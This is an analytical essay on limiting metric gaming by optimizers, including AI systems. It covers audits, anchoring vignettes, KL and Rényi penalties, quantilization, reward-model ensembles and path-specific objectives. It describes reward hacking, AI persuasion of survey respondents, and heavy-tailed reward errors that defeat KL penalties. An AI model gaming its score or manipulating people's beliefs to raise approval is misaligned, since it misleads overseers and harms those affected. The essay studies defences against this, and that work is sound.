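A developer can hide a chain of thought from a grader without anyone's permission, but most moral indicators belong to public institutions, which owe the public an explanation for what they do. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes several ways to make a metric harder to game and notes that systems chosen by public authorities must meet a higher standard of fairness and resistance to corruption.

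Secrecy works because people can't game a metric they don't know about. A police chief who doesn't know what inspectors will ask can't coach officers in the answers. Manheim warns that people must still understand the goal, or the rewards will seem arbitrary, and that they will gradually work out the metric by noticing who gets rewarded. Officials whose own performance depends on the results may also reveal it. In questions of rights, secrecy also prevents people from contesting the result. A group that a government refuses to recognise under secret criteria can't show that officials misapplied them. A ministry can reduce this problem by publishing its standards in advance and keeping only the specific questions secret until afterwards, as examiners do, but it then has to write new questions every time.

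Randomization leaves part of the scoring to chance. A donor might list five rights and draw one by lot at the end of each year to decide which governments get aid. Faking progress on a single right would then help a government only a fifth of the time. However, an AI that maximizes its expected score will treat the lottery as an average of the five, so the lottery does nothing to protect a sixth right that the donor left out. The lottery would also be hard to defend to prisoners whose government had escaped judgment on torture by luck.

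Choosing whom to inspect by lottery is easier to justify, because everyone faces the same standard. From 2003, Brazil's federal government selected municipalities by public lottery and audited their use of federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) estimated that an audit reduced later corruption by 8%.

Diversification means using several indicators. Manheim observes that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, art and science count for nothing, and that even a crude measure of them would reduce the pressure to drop them. Separate figures for different groups can also expose a misleading average. Suppose a country with an average life satisfaction of 7 takes in refugees, who come to make up a tenth of its population. The earlier residents' average rises from 7 to 7.1 and the refugees' from 4 to 5, but the national average falls to 6.89. Both groups are better off,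 yet a government rewarded for the national average would have had a reason to close the border.

Adding indicators achieves little if the same manipulation can raise all of them. Life satisfaction, trust and support for a law are all measured by surveys, so an AI that can influence respondents could raise all three. Combining indicators into a single score requires weights, and choosing weights means deciding how much satisfaction would make up for a prisoner's loss of rights. Thomas and Uminsky advise against reducing a set of metrics to a single score. Reporting the indicators separately keeps the moral disagreement visible, but it also lets a government quote whichever figure has gone up.

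They also cite SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications company that measured performance over three time periods to make gaming harder. Using several time periods could also work for a moral reform, since a plan that raises satisfaction for a month by cheering people up is unlikely to raise it for ten years.

Finally, an authority can settle part of the metric after people have acted, for example by discarding an indicator that somebody has clearly gamed. People who know this can happen have less reason to game the indicators. Waiting also suits moral questions in one way, because a society may only later realise what it should have been measuring. But if the score carries a penalty, choosing the standard afterwards resembles a retroactive law, because it judges people by a standard they couldn't have known. It also lets whoever chooses the standard help their friends. Manheim would limit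 the choice to part of the metric, explain the procedure in advance, and give the decision to someone who isn't directly involved.

These problems are smaller when less depends on the score. Manheim suggests that organisations can usually treat metrics as feedback instead of tying rewards to them. For instance, a manager could use performance figures to pair struggling employees with mentors rather than to set bonuses. Even then, someone may attach consequences to the metric later. The United Kingdom's phonics check began as a way to find young children likely to have trouble reading, but soon became a way to judge teachers and schools.

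### Telling a real gain from a raised score

Suppose the housing ministry follows its AI's advice, and two years later average life satisfaction has risen from 7.0 to 7.3. The ministry can use several tests to check whether people's lives have improved, as long as it hasn't already rewarded the AI for passing them.

The ministry can first check other indicators that a real gain should have changed but a change in survey answers wouldn't affect, such as evictions, rent arrears and hospital admissions for respiratory illness. Suppose it initially thinks a real gain and a mere change in answers are equally likely, and that each indicator has an 80% chance of improving if the gain is real and a 30% chance if it isn't. If the indicators vary independently and all three improve, the probability of a real gain rises to 95%. If they always move together because they have the same cause, they count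 as one indicator, and the probability rises only to 73%. This is why patients' own reports were so informative about English emergency departments, where hospitals controlled the official waiting times but not what patients remembered.

*Anchoring vignettes* can reveal whether people have begun to use a survey scale differently. Respondents rate their own lives and those of invented people in short descriptions. Since the descriptions don't change, a shift in how respondents rate the invented people suggests that they are using the scale differently. Gary King and colleagues (2004) used the method to compare how much say people in China and Mexico had in their government. Chinese respondents reported having more say than Mexicans did, but the order reversed once the researchers adjusted for how each group had rated the same invented people.

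The method depends on people judging themselves and the invented characters by the same standard. If an AI has persuaded respondents that nobody should expect much from life, they will probably rate the characters' lives more highly too, and the researchers can correct for this. If it has persuaded a woman only that someone in her own position can't hope for more, she may rate the characters as before, and her higher rating of her own life will then look like a real gain.

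Interviews can reveal problems that no one thought to measure. Thomas and Uminsky recommend combining metrics with accounts from the people most affected, partly because nobody can predict everything those people will experience. An interviewer could ask tenants whether the landlord has repaired the damp, how long it took, and what happened to anyone who complained. A soothing AI can probably change how a tenant feels about a damp wall more easily than it can make her forget the damp. But the ministry shouldn't let the AI, or the agency that ran the programme, choose whom to interview, and the interviews should include people who have left.

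Complaints and departures are useful evidence because people complain and leave for their own reasons. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes them as the two main ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. If satisfaction rises while more tenants than before abandon the improved flats, the ministry should be suspicious. A rise in complaints is harder to interpret, because it may mean that people, like the women in Andhra Pradesh, have learned what they are entitled to. Few departures may mean only that people have nowhere to go or, like prisoners, can't leave. Hens can't complain, but researchers can learn something about what they want by measuring how hard they will push against a weighted door to reach a nest.

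The ministry can also compare places that the AI influenced with places that it didn't. If it chooses 50 of 100 districts at random for the programme, and changes in district averages have a standard deviation of 0.2, the gap between the two groups would have a standard error of 0.04. A gap of 0.3 would then be very strong evidence that the programme raised the score. But the programme could have raised the score without improving lives, so the ministry also needs to compare evictions and the other indicators between the two groups. For the hen policy, a ministry could ask people who had never discussed farming with the AI, though such people will get harder to find as AI systems become part of ordinary life. It may also be wrong to withhold a helpful programme from half the country to get a clean comparison.

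The ministry can also check why the score rose. If a new tenancy law made people happier by giving them secure homes, the gain should be largest among tenants, appear after they get their new leases, and be small among homeowners. If homeowners report the same gain as tenants, something else raised the score. An AI that knew about this test might try to influence only the tenants, but it would also have to match the timing of the new leases, and interviewers might still notice damp in the homes.

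### Whether published scores do more good than harm

Some scholars doubt that institutions should use such scores at all. In *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016), the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry followed the experts who build international indicators of human rights, violence against women and human trafficking. She found that they tended to rely on existing data, because new data are expensive, and that people with experience of earlier indicators had the most influence over new ones. The finished numbers then looked more objective than the choices behind them. Her evidence shows in detail how an indicator comes to leave things out, but not how women or trafficked workers would have fared without one.

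The historian Jerry Muller collects cases from schools, medicine, policing and the armed forces in *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018). As Manheim quotes him, "Not all problems are soluble, and even fewer are soluble by metrics." One of the better-studied cases is the publication of death rates for heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that it led doctors and hospitals to avoid sicker patients, and that sicker patients in particular had worse outcomes, at least in the short run. Manheim also cites research suggesting that civil servants with more autonomy are more effective, and extensive measurement tends to reduce that autonomy.

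Muller approves of measurement when professionals use the figures to improve their own work, as intensive care units in Michigan did when they sharply reduced infections from catheters. He objects to rewards and penalties that depend on the figures. He selected cases to support his argument, so they can't show how often such incentives fail.

The political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons make the case for published scores in *Politics by Number* (2015). They studied the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which grades governments on their efforts against it. Countries became more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them. Kelley and Simmons argue that public comparison pressures governments because they care about their reputations. Their study is better evidence about cause and effect than a collection of cases, but it measures whether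 countries passed laws. A government that passes a law against trafficking may never prosecute anyone under it, and may deport the workers the law was supposed to protect.

Defenders of scores also point out that judgment without numbers is open to abuse. The trafficking report's grades, for example, depend partly on officials' judgment. Reuters reported in 2015 that the State Department's trafficking analysts had disagreed with its diplomats over the grades of 17 countries and had prevailed in only three. With published numerical criteria, the diplomats would have had to explain their decisions. But numbers don't prevent such interference, as the World Bank's Doing Business index showed. Human judgment can also be gamed in its own way, by what Manheim describes as currying favour with whoever gives the ratings.

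Merry also studied the trafficking report, and her findings are compatible with those of Kelley and Simmons. Published grades can lead governments to do whatever earns a better grade, and the grades can still omit much of what matters to trafficked workers. The State Department could keep using grades to pressure governments and separately pay for interviews with migrant workers that didn't affect any country's grade. It could then find out whether anti-trafficking laws had helped anyone, and governments would have less reason to interfere with the interviews.

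## Limiting how hard and by what means an AI may optimize

A ministry dividing a housing budget among 100 districts has to base the split on some indicator, so it can't treat every indicator purely as evidence. If an AI plans the spending, it will optimize that indicator. The ministry can still limit the damage, most simply by stopping the optimization early.

On the curve that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n selection, optimizing half as far as the peak, measured by the square root of the KL divergence, achieves three quarters of the maximum gain. Optimizing twice as far as the peak achieves no gain. If the peak were at 1,000 drafts, the ministry could get three quarters of the maximum gain from 11. Stopping too early is therefore safer than stopping too late when nobody knows where the peak is.

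Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they had a gold score. A ministry without one could track a held-out indicator and stop optimizing when it begins to fall, though each check makes that indicator somewhat less independent.

### Penalties for departing from ordinary behaviour

Developers who train a language model on human feedback usually let the optimizer run but charge it for distance. The model maximizes

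expected score − β × KL divergence from the reference policy,

where the reference policy is the model's behaviour before this training and β is the price of departing from it. The hope is that the reward model's errors are small for answers that resemble ordinary ones. A high β keeps the model close to its old behaviour, good or bad. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that the method gets near the best result only if the reference policy or the score is already good enough, and that lowering β lets the model exploit the score's flaws.

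Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when errors have heavy tails, no weight β on the KL penalty rules out a policy with an enormous score and no real improvement. Suppose a ministry's assistant answers citizens' questions, and the chance that an ordinary reply scores above t falls as 1/t³. One reply in a billion then scores above 1,000, always because of an error. If the assistant gives such replies 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 15 points. Its KL divergence from its original behavior is 0.15, less than the 0.19 that comes from picking the better of two drafts. If it instead gives replies that score above a million once in 100,000 times, it gets about the same gain with a divergence of 0.0003.

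The penalty fails because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more common a reply has become, weighted by how often the assistant gives that reply, which is rarely. The penalty would work if scores were normally distributed, because replies 1,000 standard deviations above the mean would be so rare that giving them 1% of the time would add about 5,000 nats to the divergence.

Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training would find such a policy, and they found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested. Starling 7B-alpha's scores looked roughly normal across 16,000 texts written by a language model, although its scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores, and a policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have gained only 0.026 points, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. They couldn't search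 every possible text, and they expect that future sources of reward could have heavier tails.

Thin-tailed errors don't guarantee a good outcome either. Kwa and colleagues show that a light penalty leads to good results if the errors have thin tails and are independent of true value. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw true scores fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there weren't independent, perhaps because the features that fool a reward model also make an answer worse.

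One remedy is to cap the score any single reply can receive. This works when very high scores are always mistakes. But a cap low enough to exclude every fraudulent score might also give the abolition of slavery the same score as a modest reform.

Another remedy is to change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes making a rare reply common much more heavily. At order 2, it is the logarithm of the average factor by which the new policy multiplies the frequency of its replies. In the example, the first policy has a Rényi divergence of 11.5 and the second 18.4, so moving to rarer and more extreme replies now increases the penalty instead of reducing it. Zhang and colleagues prove that capping the Rényi divergence limits how far the score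 can rise, for rewards with tails heavier than exponential but lighter than a power law.

They tested the idea on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and made the rewards artificially heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10 while keeping their order. They used a stronger reward model, kept out of training, as a proxy for human judgment. KL penalties gave unstable results, while higher-order Rényi penalties kept the training reward and the stronger model's score moving together more consistently. But the theorem limits only how much M can rise and doesn't guarantee that G improves.

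*Correlated Proxies* (2024) does prove an improvement in the true reward, using a penalty on chi-squared divergence, which is closely related to Rényi divergence of order 2. The penalty compares how often the old and new policies reach each situation and take each action there, not just their choices within a situation. In several simulated settings, including some from Pan and colleagues' study, it produced higher true reward than the usual penalty on choices. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the result, the penalty should be proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the score and the true reward under the reference policy. That factor is 0.46 when r is 0.89 and 0.87 when r is 0.5. To set the penalty this way, the ministry would have to know r, which it can't measure without observing G.

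### Choosing at random from the best ordinary actions

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 while at MIRI, limits departures for each action instead of on average. The designer chooses a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human official might take, weighted by how likely officials are to take them. A quantilizer ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If q is 1, it imitates the officials, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions officials might conceivably take.

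A quantilizer samples only from the highest-scoring fraction q of the base distribution, measured by probability, so it is at most 1/q times as likely as the base distribution to take any given action. If unscored harm is never negative, the expected unscored harm is also at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour. For example, if q = 0.01 and one ordinary action in a million games the indicator, a quantilizer will game it in at most one decision in 10,000 on average. A maximizer would game it whenever a gaming action had the highest score.

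In the earlier example, one of the 1,000 housing policies put landlords in charge of the questionnaires. A maximizer was practically certain to choose that policy and got an expected G of 0. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the top ten policies, so it has a 10% chance of choosing the landlord policy and an expected G of about 2.2. If no policy involved gaming, the quantilizer would do worse than the maximizer, with an expected G of about 2.4 instead of 2.9.

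Picking the best of n ordinary drafts has a similar guarantee, since a given kind of draft is at most n times as likely to appear among n drafts as in a single one. But a quantilizer gets a higher average score under the same limit on harm. If scores are normally distributed and the limit is hundredfold, its choice averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100 drafts. MIRI reports that Taylor proved no other strategy with the same guarantee does better than a quantilizer.

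The guarantee weakens when the AI acts repeatedly. A risk of one in 10,000 adds up to about 10% over 1,000 independent decisions. Plans with several steps are worse, because quantilizing three successive decisions with q = 0.01 can make a particular combination up to a million times as likely. For example, an assistant might take over the survey contract, shorten the interviews and drop the follow-up calls, three steps that each look harmless alone. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions by choosing a whole policy, but it assumes a kind of independence among the costs.

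*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on what the score leaves out. The guarantee holds if the omitted part of an action's value is never much above zero. Suppose instead that some officials visit lonely tenants, which does a lot of good but doesn't raise the score. Visits may be common in ordinary behaviour but absent from the top-scoring 1% of actions, so a quantilizer could end them all. If the omitted value has no upper or lower limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

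Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores, using recordings of people playing as the base distribution. The quantilizers beat agents that maximized the flawed score in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, the strictest quantilizer did much better in Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move forward, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in a driving task and a pinball game. The theory's guarantee applied only to pinball. Carey's quantilizers learned from a few hundred to a few thousand recordings, which can't contain many actions as rare as one in a million. One person replying in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

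### When ordinary behaviour is unjust

The guarantee compares the AI with ordinary behaviour, which may itself be bad. *When to use quantilization* assumes that people may leave some possible failures out of the score, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. Moral blind spots are mistakes people make often and still leave out. If officials wrongly refuse benefits to a minority in 5% of cases, a hundredfold limit allows the AI to refuse them every time.

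The limit also restricts improvements. Suppose an AI had advised an eighteenth-century parliament, and its base distribution was the laws such parliaments usually passed. If one bill in a million would have abolished slavery, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could have proposed abolition at most once in 10,000 attempts, however highly the score ranked it. The same bound applies to gaming, because it depends only on how rare an action is. Departure penalties also restrict rare reforms, and the Rényi penalty restricts them more because it penalizes rare actions more heavily.

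The ministry could draw its base distribution from another source, such as other countries' laws or campaigners' proposals. Reforms would then be more common in the distribution, but the ministry would no longer have long experience of how seldom the actions in it cause disasters, which is the main reason to trust it. A more modest approach is to let the AI draft unusual reforms for people to debate and to apply the strict limits only when it acts on its own.

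### Acting on several guesses about the goal

A developer can also make the score itself more cautious by training several reward models and using the lowest of their scores. A plan then scores well only if every model rates it highly. Suppose each of five models has a 10% chance of badly overrating a plan. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five overrate it is 1 in 100,000. If the mistakes have a common cause, that chance may be as high as 10%, in which case the extra models add no protection.

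In practice, different models share some of their mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that combining reward models reduced overoptimization, and that combinations of models that differed from the start of pretraining generalized better than combinations that differed only in final training. Some forms of gaming still succeeded because every model made similar errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same limit in a test where several language models judged solutions to school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the judges' combined score kept rising.

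Researchers could check the answers in mathematics, but agreement among reward models doesn't show that a moral judgment is right. If five reward models all learned from people who rarely think about hens, all five will approve a plan that harms hens, and their agreement will look like confidence. Recruiting raters from different countries would help with local prejudices, but not with a view that nearly everyone holds.

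A related method penalizes unfamiliarity instead of disagreement among models. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lowers an answer's reward when that reward comes from features that vary little among the original model's answers, because the reward model had little training on them. This can catch some strange answers that every model in a set wrongly rates highly, but it would also penalize a new moral argument.

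In inverse reward design, the AI treats the written score as evidence of what its designers wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) has the AI infer a range of possible goals from the score and the situation it was written for, then avoid outcomes that would rate very differently under those goals. The inference assumes that designers tend to choose a score that leads to good behaviour in the situation they had in mind (*Active Inverse Reward Design*, 2018).

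For example, officials chose life satisfaction as a target when an independent office ran the survey. Wanting better lives and wanting better survey answers would then have led to the same policies, so their choice doesn't show which goal they had. Suppose building clinics scores 2 points under either goal, while sending soothing messages scores 6 if the officials want better answers and 0 if they want better lives. An AI that maximizes the average score across the two goals will send the messages, which average 3 points, while one that maximizes the worst-case score will build the clinics. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists maximizing the worst-case reward among the ways to plan cautiously.

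An AI that plans for the worst case looks only at the goals it considers. If none of those goals covers hens, the AI will be certain that caging them doesn't matter. Adding every moral view that anyone has held would cover hens, but then every plan, including doing nothing, would be wrong according to at least one view.

### No credit for changing people's minds

These methods limit how far the AI goes or how much weight it gives its score, but most still reward it for results regardless of how it gets them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls a reward function consequentialist if it depends only on the outcome, not on the actions that produced it. Under such a reward, support for a hen policy counts the same whether the AI improved the policy or talked people into supporting it.

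*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a reward that gives no credit for effects that run through a chosen part of the world. The paper calls that part *delicate* if it is easy to manipulate and hard to specify a good reward for, and gives people's political beliefs as one example. The AI still observes and responds to people's beliefs, but it evaluates each action using the beliefs people would have had under some default action.

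Suppose an AI is choosing a hen policy to maximise public support. Without messages from the AI, 40% of people would support looser rules on cages and 60% would support larger cages. With its messages, support would rise to 70% for looser rules and 65% for larger cages. Under an ordinary objective, the AI would choose looser rules and send the messages, because that combination gets the most support. A path-specific objective counts only the support each policy would have without the messages, so the AI would choose larger cages and have no reason to send them.

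Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent fetching an ice cream. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. The restriction is narrow because it removes the agent's incentive to cause the fall but doesn't require the agent to prevent one.

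They also tried the method in a simulated recommendation system in which users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' tastes without noticeably reducing accuracy. It didn't stop the drift, because accurate recommendations changed users' tastes even when the system had no incentive to change them. Removing an incentive makes an AI safe only if its unintended side effects are also harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability* and think is hard to prove. If the articles a reader finds most interesting would also radicalize him, the system can radicalize him just by predicting his interests well.

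The hardest part is deciding what people would have believed without the AI's influence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines, and each has its own difficulty when the beliefs are moral:

| Baseline | How it works | Difficulty for moral views |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed state | Assume that people's views stay as they are now | Over a long plan, it ignores changes that people would have reached by themselves |
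| State baseline | Predict views from a rule about how they usually change | A past trend may reflect propaganda as well as argument |
| Policy baseline | Simulate how views would develop if the AI followed a trusted default policy | Someone has to decide which default is neutral |

The policy baseline is the most principled, but experiments can't fully check it. A ministry can compare districts where the AI acts with districts where it doesn't, but it can't observe people living under the AI's new housing policy while holding the opinions they would have had without the AI. Farquhar and colleagues note that, except for effects over a single step, researchers can calculate path-specific effects only with further assumptions, such as those built into a simulation.

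"Without the AI" is also ambiguous. A woman who doesn't ask the ministry's assistant about hens may ask another company's assistant or see an egg industry advertisement. Opinions formed without any AI might be worse, as the sugar merchant's were before he read the testimony.

A stricter rule would penalize the AI for any difference between people's actual views and the baseline. That would also discourage side effects, which a path-specific objective ignores, but it would punish the AI when telling people the truth changed their views. The path-specific objective only withholds credit for such changes. Still, much moral progress consists of people changing their minds for good reasons. An AI that gets no credit for this can pursue better policies but can't aim at that kind of progress. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what counts as delicate a complicated ethical decision. On moral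 questions, withholding credit seems right for any AI whose success depends on people's approval.

### Limits that institutions can impose

A government can forbid some plans regardless of their scores, instead of building every limit into the AI's objective. If an index deducts 5 points for each wrongful detention, an AI maximizing it will accept a detention that adds 6 points elsewhere. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights should work as *side constraints*, which restrict what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal instead of being part of the goal. Under such a constraint, the AI can't choose the plan with the wrongful detention, even if it would prevent two others.

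Someone still has to test whether a plan respects the constraint, and an AI can search for plans that pass the test but violate the right, just as a law can contain every listed safeguard and still violate it. The AI will also tend to choose plans close to the limit of what the constraint allows. If the law allows the police to hold suspects for 48 hours, an AI whose objective favors detention will recommend 47. Constraints can also protect injustice. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the United States Supreme Court relied partly on the constitutional protection of property to strike down a federal limit on slavery.

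A veto lets the people a plan would harm block it, and they may know about harms that no index records. Residents of the homeless hostel could have blocked its closure even though closing it was going to raise the average. But a veto for everyone affected would have let slave owners block abolition. A veto only for people whose basic rights are at stake is easier to defend, though the government then has to decide who those people are. Hens would need a guardian with the power to refuse on their behalf, which even the Whanganui River's guardians lack.

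Protecting dissent is less burdensome than a veto and preserves information that an AI might otherwise have a reason to suppress. Since 1971, the State Department has had a Dissent Channel through which American diplomats can object to a policy without risking punishment. In January 2017, about 1,000 officials used it to oppose a ban on travel from several mainly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary suggested that they should accept the policy or leave, and the government kept a version of the ban. Protecting dissenters from punishment doesn't ensure that anyone acts on their objections, but it does leave a record, provided that the AI isn't rewarded for reducing the number of objections.

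Trials limit how many people a mistake can affect. A ministry could use the AI's plan in five of its 100 districts for a year while the rest wait. But small trials often miss rare harms. If a plan seriously harms one person in 1,000, a trial with 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including no victims. Some effects are also irreversible. The ministry can reopen a hostel, but it can't restore the opinions people held before a year of conversations with the AI. Plans that work through persuasion therefore need stricter approval before a trial begins.

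An expiry date ends an indicator's use as a target unless someone renews it. This gives officials, companies and AI systems less time to learn how to game the indicator, and it requires a regular decision about whether the indicator still tracks anything worthwhile. American states tried something similar with public agencies. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general "sunset" law, which closes agencies unless the legislature renews them, and many other states followed. Several later dropped their laws because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. An indicator could easily become as permanent as those agencies, especially if its reviewers have come to care about the number itself. The review should include people whose careers don't depend on the indicator, and the AI rewarded for improving it shouldn't prepare the evidence.

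### Which Goodhart effects each measure addresses

| Measure | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | Narrows the gap between M and G, but gives up some gain | Helps if it stops before the old relation fails | Helps only if shortcuts take a long search to find | Little help |
| KL penalty | As above | Helps if errors have thin tails | Helps if shortcuts are rare in ordinary behaviour and errors have thin tails | Little help |
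| Rényi or chi-squared penalty | As above | Helps with many heavy-tailed errors too | Helps if shortcuts are rare in ordinary behaviour | Little help |
| Quantilization | As above | Limits expected harm to 1/q times the ordinary level | Same limit | Same limit on the AI's own gaming, none on other people's |
| Lowest of several reward models | Helps if errors are independent | Helps if the models disagree about unusual cases | Helps if one model recognises the shortcut | Gaming has to fool every model |
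| Inverse reward design | No help | Helps in situations the designers didn't foresee | Helps if one of the possible goals rejects the shortcut | Little help |
| Path-specific objective | No help | No help | Removes credit for the chosen paths | Removes one motive from the AI, none from other people |
| Rights constraints, vetoes and dissent | No help | Can block a harmful plan that scores well | Can block a shortcut that someone notices | Helps if those who object are independent |
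| Trials and expiry dates | A second trial can reveal luck | A trial can reveal a failure before it spreads | Helps if independent evidence shows that lives didn't improve | Leaves less time to learn how to game the indicator |

Because these measures have different gaps, a ministry would want to combine several of them, but some combinations weaken a guarantee. Suppose it first removes every plan that fails a rights check and then quantilizes over the rest with q = 0.01. If only one ordinary plan in ten passes the check, the filtering makes each remaining plan ten times as likely as it was in ordinary behaviour, and quantilization can multiply that by another 100. A gaming plan that passes the check can therefore become 1,000 times as likely as it was in ordinary behaviour. The ministry would have to raise q to 0.1 to restore the hundredfold limit.
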